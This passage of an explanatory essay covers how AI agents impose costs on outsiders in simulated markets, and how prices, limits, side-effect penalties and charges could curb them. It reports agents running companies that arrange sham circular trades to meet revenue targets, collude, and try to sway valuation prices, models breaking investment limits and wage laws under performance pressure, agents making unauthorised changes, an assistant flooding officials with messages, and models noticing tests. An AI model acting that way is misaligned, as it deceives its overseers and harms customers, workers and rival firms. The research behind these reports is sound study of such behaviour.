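An owner going by the first column alone would slightly prefer Sol to Astra, but Sol left the eight companies as a group worse off, while Astra left them better off. The companies lost money overall in every market that the eight models ran, so Astra's $467,000 is a reduction in their combined loss, not a profit.

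The companies' accounts suggest a reason for the difference. Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity and won more orders, and its rivals lost more revenue than they saved in costs. Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than their revenue fell. Yan and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

### How much the results vary

Three seeds are not many, and the averages hide large differences. The paper gives the effect on each rival separately, and adding these up for each run produces the following totals:

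| Effect on the seven rivals | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 11 | −$333,000 | +$366,000 |
| Seed 29 | +$197,000 | +$519,000 |
| Seed 47 | −$528,000 | +$167,000 |
| Seed 11, first repeat | −$347,000 | −$168,000 |
| Seed 11, second repeat | −$320,000 | +$313,000 |

Sol harmed its rivals by almost the same amount each time the researchers repeated the run with seed 11, but helped them with seed 29. Astra helped its rivals in the original runs with all three seeds, but harmed them in one of the repeats. Results varied similarly between replays of Amar's supply-chain game.

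The effect also depends on the reference policy. For seed 11, the researchers tried a second reference, a company that keeps its initial settings for all 500 days. Compared with that passive company, Sol still cost its rivals about $354,000. Astra had helped rivals by an average of $170,000 in the three seed-11 comparisons with the rule, but it cost them $152,000 compared with the passive company. A company that never changes its plans is probably an easy competitor, which may explain the difference. The evidence that Sol harms rivals is somewhat stronger than the evidence that Astra helps them.

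Effects on individual rivals are even less certain. Only four of the 56 pairs of an agent and a rival had an average effect larger than the standard deviation, which measures how much the effect varied between runs.

### Rivals are not the public

The paper calls effects on rivals externalities, but many of them, such as orders lost to Sol, work through prices. Yan and colleagues note that their scores leave out customers' welfare and wider social costs. The simulation also has no labour market, so an agent could not save money at workers' expense.

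Tests that leave out customers can make a harmful agent look helpful. In Lee's market for pricing agents, the move to the monopoly price causes an $18 loss for every 100 potential buyers, but a test that counted only sellers would record a $48 gain. The scores do not show whether Astra's rivals did better because they stopped wasting money or because competition weakened and customers paid more. In every seed, one rival spent less on innovation when Astra was in the market, which saved it money but may have left its customers with worse products.

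### Farmers, roasters and retailers

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supply chain in which language models run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. The model being tested runs one roaster, and copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 run the other five companies.

The benchmark ranks models by the roaster's own income, but the researchers also publish the income of all six companies, including in runs where a simple rule-based program managed the roaster. Subtracting each company's income in those runs from its income when a model managed the roaster gives a rough version of matched replacement. The figures are averages of three runs, in thousands of dollars, and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

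| Change compared with the rule-based roaster | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roaster itself | +12.7 | +11.2 | +2.4 |
| Two farms | −1.4 | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Rival roaster | −8.1 | −6.8 | −10.7 |
| Two retailers | +6.0 | +9.2 | +19.0 |
| All six companies | +9.2 | +19.5 | +16.7 |

Sonnet comes first in the official ranking, but the six companies together did better with Astra or Opus. Opus itself made little because it sold to the retailers at low prices. Sonnet bargained hard with the farms, offering on average 15% less than they asked, while the other models offered 2% to 9% less. It paid about $4 a kilogram, and the others paid $5 to $7. The farms had only two roasters to sell to, and Sugiura and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's lead was largely a transfer of money from the farms.

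The rule-based roaster's income varied by several thousand dollars between runs, so the farms' small loss in the table could be due to chance. The comparison with other models is more convincing, because the two farms earned a total of $3,100 when Sonnet ran the roaster and roughly $5,000 to $13,000 when another model did. The simulation has no accounts for coffee drinkers or farm workers.

### Sham sales, and a rival that refused

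None of the models in those 90-day runs traded with the rival roaster or even messaged it. This changed when the researchers told both roasters that they had to reach $20,000 in revenue in 30 days or be replaced, and that profit did not matter. No model had reached this target in earlier 30-day runs.

To reach its revenue target, GPT-6 Astra, running a coffee roaster, proposed that it and a rival roaster sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would record $30,000 of revenue, and the payments would cancel out. When another copy of Astra ran the rival, the two made such a trade in all three runs. As the rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro also agreed in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time, replying that the revenue would have "no real economic substance".

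When given a profit target instead, two Astra agents sold each other a kilogram of raw coffee for $12,000, and each recorded a profit of almost that amount. The scheme also hurt both retailers, which took no part in it, because one of the agents then turned down their real orders to avoid using the overpriced coffee.

Inflated trades became rare when changed accounting rules required the roasters to revalue their stock at market prices at the end of the run. The two Astra agents made such a trade in only one of three runs, and the other pairs made none. But the Astra agents then tried to influence the market price used in the valuation. Adding one sentence to the prompt that either warned of an audit or banned fraud also stopped the inflated trades. A written ban did not reliably prevent collusion in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, but a sham sale, like a misreported die roll, is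 easier for an agent to recognise than collusion.

Sonnet could stop the scheme by refusing to take part, because a circular trade needs a partner. A supplier with other customers can likewise refuse a bad price. The people beside the road have no such power, so an honest trading partner protects them only when it considers their interests.

### Breaking a rule without being asked

Ling, Han and Wang (2026) show in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* why it is not enough to test an agent's safety by asking it to do something wrong, as developers often do. Their test, EconSafeBench, has 828 cases in which an agent manages investments, quotes prices for shares, advises clients, sets wages or runs an online platform. The agent acts through software commands, so in most cases a program can check whether a trade or a wage broke a rule.

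The researchers wrote similar cases that differ in where the pressure to break a rule comes from. In one version, the user asks the agent to break it. In another, the user's request is proper, but someone else, such as a manager or client, pushes for a violation. In the third, nobody asks for a violation, and the agent has only a performance target. Across all cases, the eight models broke the rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions.

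One rule limits how much of a fund an agent may put into a single risky investment. When the user asked the agent to exceed the limit, none of the eight models did. When the agent had only a target for returns, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded the limit in 92% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. A firm that tested GPT-5.4-mini only with requests to exceed the limit would have missed these violations.

Models may refuse a request to exceed the trading limit because the request draws attention to it. With only a return target, a model may choose the size of the trade by expected profit and never compare it with the limit. Minimum wages produced the opposite pattern: GPT-5.4-mini never set an illegal wage when given only a cost target, but did so in 96% of cases when the user asked. The wage prompts state the legal minimum, which may explain why few models broke it without being asked. It does not explain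 why models agreed to set illegal wages but refused to exceed the trading limit, so a test needs both kinds of case.

Some of the figures are also easy to misread because they leave out cases in which the agent did nothing. When users asked GLM-5 to set an illegal wage, it took no action 71% of the time. Its reported violation rate of 57% covers only the remaining cases, so it set an illegal wage in about 17% of all cases.

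In a second experiment of 30 rounds, the researchers made the agent's target harder every ten rounds, while a control group kept the original target. In the wage task, the final target was 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models then paid illegal wages, in 47% to 100% of the last ten rounds. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. In the investment task, all eight respected the limit for the first ten rounds, but seven broke it at least 90% of the time as soon as the target became impossible to reach legally. The control groups broke no rules in either task, so the harder target caused the violations.

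The agent could not meet these targets lawfully, which makes the test severe. But a manager who does not know the local wage law, or how long a legal delivery takes, could easily set such a target. Losses may create similar pressure. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) ran simulated economies in which many agent-run businesses went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents used, sometimes for the worse.

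Most of the models in EconSafeBench are at least a generation old, so the percentages will become outdated. The test also covers only harms that break a specific rule. An agent that booked the diesel truck for every shipment would have a violation rate of zero, because booking it is legal.

### Opinions about green suppliers

A firm might try to learn how an agent treats the environment by asking it. Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, gave language models standard questionnaires about business ethics and environmental cooperation with suppliers and customers. The answers differed significantly between models. They also changed substantially when the researchers told the models to answer as employees of companies with different cultures, such as those that value teamwork or performance.

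A description of the company in an agent's prompt might therefore affect its advice on suppliers, even if the description never mentions the environment. Fish and colleagues similarly found that a phrase about protecting profits raised prices. But a questionnaire measures what a model writes about suppliers, not which ones it chooses. A model could call green suppliers very important and still book the truck for $1,000 rather than the train for $1,100. A more direct test would give the model both offers, with and without the company description, and count how often it booked the train.

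### Whether the models think it is a game

All of these experiments are simulations, and a model may detect this. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Manthorpe (2026) reports that the model recognised that its vending machine was not real. According to BusinessDay, its instructions were also to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. A model that forms a cartel in what it treats as a game may not form one when it serves real customers.

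The results could also understate the harm if a model that recognises a test behaves better than it would at work. We cannot tell whether the results overstate or understate the harm just from knowing that the model noticed the simulation.

Comparisons within a test are less affected by this problem. Ling and colleagues tested both groups in equally artificial settings, so a general habit of treating simulations as games cannot explain why only the group with rising targets broke the rules. Models also behave differently from one another in the same simulation. Astra proposed sham sales in the coffee market and Sonnet refused them, though the sales would not have hurt a real investor. These comparisons are better evidence of what makes misconduct more likely than of how often it would happen in a real company.

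The objection is also weaker for ordinary external costs, because an agent that picks the cheapest legal truck is following its instructions and has no obvious reason to choose differently when the truck is real. By contrast, an agent that lies to a supplier might not do so if it thought the supplier was real.

Tests with real money avoid the problem but have other limits. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which also ranks agents by profit, models start real businesses and sell to real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. This protected the public, but the test therefore cannot show whether the agents would have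 sent spam or refused refunds if allowed to.

As a compromise, a test can give an agent real information but stop its actions from reaching anyone. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline had passed. They could read the live web, but the researchers intercepted every outgoing message and simulated the reply. A shipper could similarly give an agent real freight requests and block the orders it places.

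### Designing a test before deployment

A test of external costs has to count the costs to people outside the deal. The refund experiment shows how simple this can be. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of a member of Parliament and 18 to local councillors. If each message had taken someone five minutes to handle, together they would have taken almost 16 hours of other people's time, worth about £310 at £20 an hour. The claim was for a £350 refund that the user could not get. The assistant's own record would leave out other people's time and show only that the claim was unsuccessful.

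A test of a freight agent could keep accounts of exhaust on residential streets, hours that other trucks spend waiting, and overtime and injuries at carriers. Testers can record these in kilograms, hours and cases before assigning them a money value. Customers also need an account, because without one higher prices will look like a gain for everyone. Rivals' profits should be recorded separately, since most changes in them are price effects.

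A test also needs a reference policy to compare the agent with. In the earlier example of 10,000 shipments, an agent that always books the cheaper truck costs other people $660,000 more than the human buyers do, but the same as a rule that always picks the lowest price. The firm's current practice is the better reference for deciding whether to deploy the agent, because it shows how deployment would affect outsiders. Adding a second reference would show how much the result depends on the choice of reference, as it did for Astra.

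The test also needs many runs. Sol's effect on rivals in *CEO Arena* had a standard deviation of about $375,000 across the three seeds. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds. Here it is about $217,000, almost as large as the average effect of $221,000. Reducing it to half the size of the effect would take about 12 seeds, and detecting an effect of $50,000 equally clearly would take about 225. Each seed needs one run with the agent and one with the reference. If each run cost about $124, the price of a 90-day run of CoffeeBench, 12 pairs would cost around $3,000 and 225 pairs around $56,000, which is still small for a firm that plans to let an agent spend millions.

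Finally, the test has to include many copies of the agent. Suppose sixty firms each send one truck to the yard discussed earlier, which can unload forty trucks an hour. Thirty trucks arrive at 8 a.m. and thirty at 9. If up to ten of the 9 a.m. firms adopt an agent that moves their trucks to 8, nobody waits. If all thirty do, twenty trucks have to wait. A test with ten or fewer copies would therefore find no harm. Researchers should increase the number of copies step by step and record how each increase affects everyone else. A shipper can't easily do this alone, because it doesn't know how many other firms use the same agent. The agent's vendor does, so it is better placed to run this part of the test.

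## Writing external costs into the objective

If tests show that a freight agent harms people outside the deal, its owner can change the objective. The most direct way is to price the harm and add that price to the cost of each option. The owner can also set a limit on the harm, penalise the agent for disturbing its surroundings, charge it for the losses it causes others, or tell it in words what to avoid.

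### A price on the harm

Instead of minimising the private cost c(x), the agent minimises

c(x) + p × h(x)

Here h(x) is the measured harm of option x, for example in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and p is a shadow price, a money value for something that has no market price. In the earlier choice between shipping by truck for $1,000 and by train for $1,100, suppose the truck emits 0.7 tonnes and the train 0.2. Rail costs $100 more and avoids 0.5 tonnes, so the agent switches to rail once p exceeds $200 a tonne.

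Many companies already have such a price for their own emissions. Semafor's *More companies put their own price on carbon emissions* (2025) reports that 1,753 companies, including about half of the world's 500 largest, use one, up 89% from 2021. For some companies the price is only an accounting exercise, while others spend money because of it. Fewer than 600 companies told CDP, which collects environmental data from firms, that they charged an actual fee in 2024, according to Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft, Autodesk and SwissRe among companies with highest internal carbon fees*.

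In 2021, internal carbon prices were generally lower than the price of a European Union emissions permit, then $44.80 a tonne, according to Sustainable Investor's *More corporates introducing internal carbon prices*. Even at that permit price, the agent would count the truck in the example as $1,031 and the train as $1,109, so it would still book the truck.

The evidence that internal carbon prices reduce emissions is weak. Companies with a price were more likely to set emissions targets or use more renewable energy, but a company that cares about its emissions might do all of these things anyway. WBCSD's *How internal carbon pricing can support capital allocation and risk management* argues that a price's usefulness depends less on its level than on where and how it is applied, and who in the firm applies it. A procurement agent has an advantage here because it can add the price to every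 bid, whereas a price that appears only in an annual report does not affect orders.

### Who chooses the price

The German Environment Agency puts the climate damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at €300, while EU permits sold for an average of €73.43 in 2025. If the two freight offers were in euros, the agent would choose rail at €300 a tonne and the truck at €73.43.

An owner might let the agent's language model choose the price. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, asked 31 models what a tonne of emissions costs society and what it should cost. Most answers were between €50 and €200, so an agent using its own model's estimate would usually book the truck. The models tended to set the price of a tonne below their estimate of the damage it does. Their general environmental attitudes also shifted when the researchers gave them a role, such as chief financial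 officer or environmental campaigner, or when the user claimed to have one. An agent working for a finance department might therefore value the same tonne differently from one working for a sustainability team, unless the owner fixes the price.

Owners also have a reason to choose a low carbon price, since they pay for the rail ticket. Using a public agency's figure gives them less discretion. The owner should subtract any carbon charge already included in the carrier's bid, or the agent will count the same harm twice.

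### A limit on the harm

With a limit, the agent minimises c(x) subject to h(x) ≤ H, where H is the most harm the owner will accept. One way to solve this problem is to minimise

c(x) + λ × (h(x) − H)

and look for the value of λ, called the multiplier, at which the agent just meets the limit. Since λ × H is the same for every option, this gives the same choice as a price of λ per unit of harm. The multiplier also shows how fast the owner's cost would fall if the limit were slightly looser.

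In the earlier speed example, a trip costs its owner least at 60 miles per hour, and driving s miles per hour slower adds s² dollars. The multiplier is the slope of that cost, 2s. A limit of 58 therefore implies a price of $4 per mile per hour, which equals the harm in the example. A limit of 55 implies $10, two and a half times the harm. A manager who sets a limit also implicitly sets a price, and can calculate the multiplier to check whether that price is sensible.

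A limit is safer than a price when harm rises sharply beyond some point and the owner is unsure how the agent will respond to a price. The yard in earlier examples can unload forty trucks at 8 a.m. A $20 fee might keep arrivals to forty, but if firms value the early slot more than expected, fifty-five trucks may come and fifteen will have to wait. A limit of forty bookings prevents this however much firms value the slot. For carbon dioxide, a price is usually better, because a tonne does about the same harm whoever emits it, and a strict limit could force a firm to spend heavily to avoid the last few tonnes.

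Limits can also be too rigid. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a rule against irreversible changes, which would stop an agent from making an omelette however much someone wanted one. Badly placed limits are easy to evade. If the owner allows 0.5 tonnes of emissions per truck, a carrier can split the load between two trucks that emit 0.4 tonnes each, so the limit should apply to the whole order.

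An owner can also do the reverse, minimising harm within a limit on cost or delay. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) does this for AI agents' own computing by choosing when and on which of four electricity grids to run a task. Compared with average emissions across the four grids, it cut carbon by up to 57.9% when tasks had 24 hours to finish and by 34.9% when they had three. With the three-hour deadline, it did only 3.3% better than always picking the grid that was cleanest at the start, so that simple rule would have achieved most of the saving.

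### Penalties for changing the world

Prices and limits work only for harms that someone has listed. Before language-model agents existed, AI safety researchers looked for a general penalty that would also discourage unlisted harms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested discouraging agents from having large effects on their environment, and noted that it is hard to choose a baseline for measuring those effects.

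Krakovna and colleagues showed that the choice of baseline affects how a penalized agent behaves. Their agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline and β is the weight on the penalty. They tested it in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. They also tried using the world as it would have been without the agent. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt then collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The researchers avoided both problems by comparing each step with doing nothing at that step.

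They also proposed a measure of distance called relative reachability. For each possible state of the world, it records how much harder that state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, and it averages these losses:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(a, s) is higher when the agent can get from state a to state s more easily. Pushing a box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the penalty is larger than for pushing it along an open wall. With this measure and the step-by-step baseline, the agent behaved well in all three main test worlds. But the exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

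Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent some spare goals that it does not have to pursue. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each spare goal after acting and after doing nothing, and pays a penalty for the difference:

reward − λ × average over spare goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

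If the agent could score 10 on a spare goal after doing nothing, the difference is 6 whether the action would lower that score to 4 or raise it to 16. The method therefore discourages large improvements as well as damage.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger game in which an agent can disturb patterns of living cells while doing its job. The researchers used a single, automatically generated spare goal. On one task, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. On a second task, side effects fell by only a quarter. On a third task, they fell by 37%, but the agent also earned less reward. When λ was too large, the agent stopped moving.

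These methods would probably miss much of the harm that freight does. They penalise easily reversible changes only lightly, so they would give little weight to a traffic jam that clears within the hour, even though the drivers don't get their time back. They also measure what the agent itself can still do. A truck's exhaust does not reduce the agent's ability to deliver goods, so it would count only if the agent's model of the world included residents' health.

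### Counting what others want

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes an agent that directly considers its effects on others. It quotes the 2016 paper's remark that avoiding side effects is "a proxy for the things we really care about: avoiding negative externalities". The agent maximises its own reward plus each other agent's expected reward weighted by a "caring coefficient". If every coefficient is 1 and the rewards are in money, the agent minimises social cost.

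In one of their gridworlds, two agents each need the only key to a factory. The first agent chooses its behaviour according to its caring coefficient for the second:

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | Its own reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
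| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and gains the second 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 (about 1.1%) is enough for the first agent to return it, compared with about 45% for the freight agent. A coefficient above 1 just moves the loss from one agent to the other. In another example, an agent with a coefficient of 10 for a neighbour spent 50 points on a fence around the neighbour's garden, and the fence forced a third agent to take a longer route.

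To use this method, the designer has to know what the other agents want and put their rewards on a common scale. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the coefficients may be difficult, and they leave open how to obtain realistic estimates of other agents' goals.

### Side effects of language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Several overseers, such as smaller models, score each proposed action, and the penalty grows with the difference between its scores and those of a cautious alternative. The user chooses an acceptable rate of harm, and the software adjusts the weight on the penalty to meet it. With a target of 5%, one harmful action raises the weight by as much as nineteen harmless ones lower it. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the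 actual rates came close to the targets. But the software has to learn whether each action did harm, and a shipper rarely hears from people along its routes.

A more common approach is to specify what the agent may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of permitted changes. The agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which studies coding agents, calls this combination "harmful success". Among the office agents, the share of runs with an unauthorised change ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the agents completed similar numbers of tasks.

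In a smaller study with three of the models, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. Asking helps when the agent may misunderstand its user. It does little in the truck example, because the agent would ask the shipper, who saves $100, to confirm the order.

### Charging each agent for the loss it causes

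Another option is to leave the agent's objective alone and charge the agent for its effect on everyone else. The agent pays the highest total value the others could achieve without it, minus the total value they achieve with it. Economists call the general scheme the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.

Suppose three firms want the last 8 a.m. slot at the yard. The slot is worth $90 to firm A, $60 to B and $20 to C. Each firm's agent reports a value, and the yard gives the slot to the firm with the highest value, A. Without A, the slot would have gone to B, so A's presence costs B $60, and A pays that amount. B and C pay nothing, because neither changes who gets the slot.

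The agents have good reason to report honestly. If A's agent reports $50, it loses a slot that would have gained A $30. If B's agent reports $100, it wins but pays $90 for a slot worth $60 to B. The scheme fails if the firms cooperate. For example, if one vendor runs both firms' agents, B's agent can report zero, and A then pays only $20.

The scheme is harder to apply to exhaust fumes. Suppose the residents also report a value, and the truck is worth $100 more than rail to the shipper, while rail is worth $220 more than the truck to the residents. The rule chooses rail but charges the residents $100, because without them the shipper would have had its truck. This illustrates Coase's point that harm is reciprocal. To make the shipper pay, someone has to decide that the residents have a right to clean air, estimate their loss from each option, and charge the shipper $300 for the truck or $80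 for rail.

The calculation should also include customers, or an agent would have to pay in full for winning orders from its rivals. Even then, the charge depends on what would have happened without the agent, which researchers can find out by rerunning a simulation but not in a real market.

### Instructions and defaults

A language-model agent can take its goals in plain English, so an owner could tell it to weigh emissions. Without such an instruction, its choice depends on its training. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025) offered six models a choice of four flights, where the cleanest flight cost more. Two models chose it about half the time and the other four chose it between 0% and 17% of the time, while 28% of people chose it. The order of the options also changed the models' choices. All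 six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly evidence that default choices can vary greatly between developers.

Instructions can make a large difference to whether an agent avoids external costs. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), ten models booked outings for a customer who never mentioned animal welfare. Some options harmed animals, such as a bullfight or an elephant ride. With a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its agent), GPT-5.5 chose a harmless outing only 19% of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 65% of the time. Describing the company as one that favours trips that are good for people, animals and places raised the rate of harmless choices by 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average of 48.

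Choosing at random would have given a harmless outing 65% of the time, but that is a harsh baseline because the researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request. A conscientious human travel agent might also have booked many of the harmful options. The effect of the prompt is more convincing because the options were the same in both conditions.

The models' default caution also seemed to depend on publicity. They avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1%. Across the 13 scenarios, they tended to avoid an activity more often when welfare concerns made up a larger share of the public discussion about it. If the same is true of freight, agents may avoid notorious suppliers but ignore the external costs of ordinary diesel trucks.

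Instructions about values are also vague. "Prefer low-emission carriers" does not specify whether the agent should pay $100 or $1,000 extra for rail. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), stating a value in the prompt changed which products shopping agents chose, but the agents stopped searching once they found an item they could justify, and promotional cues strongly swayed them. An agent told to buy sustainably may therefore settle for the first carrier that advertises itself as green. An instruction to add $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide to every quote is more precise, and the owner can check whether the agent followed it.

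Leaving the choice to a human approver may not help much either. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two experiments with 529 people in total. Telling them only that a product was sustainable left their choices at chance. The odds of a sustainable choice roughly doubled when they were told about the product's benefits or that others had chosen it.

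### When the carrier reports too little

In the truck-and-rail example, an agent that counts external costs in full compares $1,300 for the truck with $1,180 for rail. If the carrier supplies the figure for the truck's harm, it can win the job by understating that harm by more than 40%. Reporting $180 instead of $300 lowers the truck's total to $1,180, the same as rail's, and at any lower figure the agent prefers the truck.

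Giving harm a higher weight means that more of it must be hidden for the agent to choose the truck, but it does not remove the problem. If the agent multiplies reported harm by w, it chooses the truck whenever the truck's reported harm is below 80 + 100/w dollars. At double weight, this threshold is $130. At half weight, it is $280, so hiding slightly more than $20 of harm is enough. An owner who cautiously gives harm a low weight therefore makes cheating very easy.

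Other methods have the same weakness. A carrier would have to hide two thirds of its harm to meet a limit of $100 per shipment, but if it did, the limit would offer no protection. A side-effect penalty covers only changes that appear in the agent's data. The auction for the yard slot rewards firms for reporting their own values honestly, but gives a carrier no reason to be honest about the harm it does to other people's lungs. A language model told to care about the environment may have little information beyond the carrier's own description.

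Honest errors are less dangerous, because the agent can choose rail even with a fairly rough estimate. A rough figure from someone with no stake in the result can therefore be better than a precise one from the carrier. The owner can calculate emissions from the distance, the load and the vehicle's registered type, using the same formula for every bidder. The owner can also assume the highest emissions for any truck without documents, which gives carriers with clean trucks a reason to provide them.

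Audits can also deter false reports. Suppose a carrier makes $50 from a job it wins by lying, and the shipper checks one job in ten. If the carrier keeps the $50 either way, the contractual penalty has to exceed $500 to make lying unprofitable. This works only if the shipper wants to know the truth, and a shipper that added the harm term for show has a reason not to, because it saves $100 every time it believes a false report.

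### The cost of acting alone

A firm that adds the full harm term pays $100 more per shipment than a competitor that does not. If it raises its prices to cover this, it will lose some customers. Suppose half of its 10,000 shipments go to a competitor that uses trucks. The firm's switch to rail then spares others $1.1 million in harm instead of $2.2 million. The switch still helps, but the firms that do the least harm lose business to their competitors.

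This objection is weaker where the first reductions are cheap. Few firms would lose a customer over the $1 it costs to slow the truck by one mile per hour. Some companies also expect governments to charge for carbon later, so an internal price now may keep them from signing contracts that such a charge would make expensive.

Developers could reduce the disadvantage by including the harm term by default. If a vendor's freight agent added a public carbon price to every bid unless the customer switched it off, many competing firms would start with the same objective. But firms under pressure to cut costs would have a reason to switch it off, and a rival vendor could advertise an agent that ignores carbon. A government charge is not voluntary, and competitors in the same market have to pay it too. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts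 87 carbon pricing policies worldwide.

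## Charges and rules that put a price on the harm

Government charges suit agents that minimise cost, because the charge t(x) becomes part of the bill. The agent then picks the option with the lowest c(x) + t(x), and its objective doesn't have to change.

The earlier choice was between a truck for $1,000 and rail for $1,100. Charges equal to the harm ($300 for the truck and $80 for rail) raise the prices to $1,300 and $1,180, so the agent books rail. A flat charge of $200 per shipment raises them to $1,200 and $1,300, so the agent books the truck, as it would with no charge. The agent switches to rail only if the truck's charge exceeds rail's by more than $100.

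The level of the charges affects whether customers ship at all. Charging $220 for the truck and nothing for rail sets the right difference between the two. But a customer who values the delivery at $1,120 would then send it by rail for $1,100, gaining $20 while the train does $80 of harm. The full charges would stop that shipment by adding $80 to the price of rail.

Faivre and Cen (2026) make a similar point about data centres in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. A tax on the electricity they use encourages them to use less, while a tax on the capacity they reserve encourages steadier demand. The taxed quantity also has to be measurable, which is easy for fuel but not for the exhaust that children breathe outside a school.

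A deposit can help when harm is hard to prove. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites Michigan's bottle deposits, which led to a 95% return rate after one year. A government could similarly collect $300 on every shipment and refund $220 on proof that it went by rail. The carrier would then have to prove that its harm was low, instead of the government having to prove that it was high.

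Agents may respond to charges more consistently than people do, because they can recalculate for every order and act on a difference of a few dollars. They will respond just as consistently to a poorly designed charge. If the charge depends on a truck's registered class but not on the state of its exhaust filter, a price-minimising agent will still favour a cheap carrier with worn-out filters.

### New York's congestion charge

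Since 5 January 2025, most cars have had to pay $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times, which on weekdays run from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. The largest trucks pay $21.60. Overnight rates are a quarter of the peak rates.

The MTA, the public transport authority that collects the toll, compared the first ten months with earlier traffic counts. Its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) found that about 11% fewer vehicles entered than expected without the toll, and that speeds were 4.6% higher than a year before. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted mix of other large American cities. They estimate that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain fell from 15% in the first four months to 10% after that, probably because some drivers came back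 once they learned that the roads were faster.

The second estimate is the better guide to the toll's effect, because a year-on-year comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed. But some measures suggest the opposite. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) notes that the city's indicator, based on yellow taxis, fell.

In the two-road example, the toll made no driver better off until somebody spent the revenue, but New York's toll helped some drivers directly. Cook and colleagues found that trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4% to 1.9% faster, because people who stopped driving into Manhattan also stopped using the roads leading there. Drivers on these trips don't pay the toll, and there are so many of them that their small gains make up most of the total benefit to drivers.

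The toll has done little to improve air quality. Warren (2026) reports in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* that the city health department found only minor effects on pollution and no increase near highways outside the zone. Cook and colleagues detected no change in fine particles, spending at shops and restaurants, or foot traffic. The effect on business is harder to measure than the effect on speed. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) shows that ignoring spillovers between neighbourhoods can switch the estimated effect on Manhattan's economy from a gain to a loss, or the reverse.

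Truck entries, the most relevant result for logistics agents, fell by only about 2%, or 500 a day. Car drivers shifted some trips to just before 5 a.m., but truck drivers did not. A large truck saves $16.20 by entering overnight, which is 81 cents per delivery if it makes twenty, and each shop would need someone there before dawn to take the goods. An agent that could easily renegotiate delivery times with all twenty shops might move more trips to the overnight hours, but nobody has yet shown this.

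The toll is also only loosely related to the harm a truck causes. A truck pays the same whether it drives in the zone for ten minutes or eight hours, so once it is inside, the toll gives a routing agent no further reason to avoid busy streets. A per-mile charge that varied by street and hour would give the agent a reason to avoid them throughout the trip.

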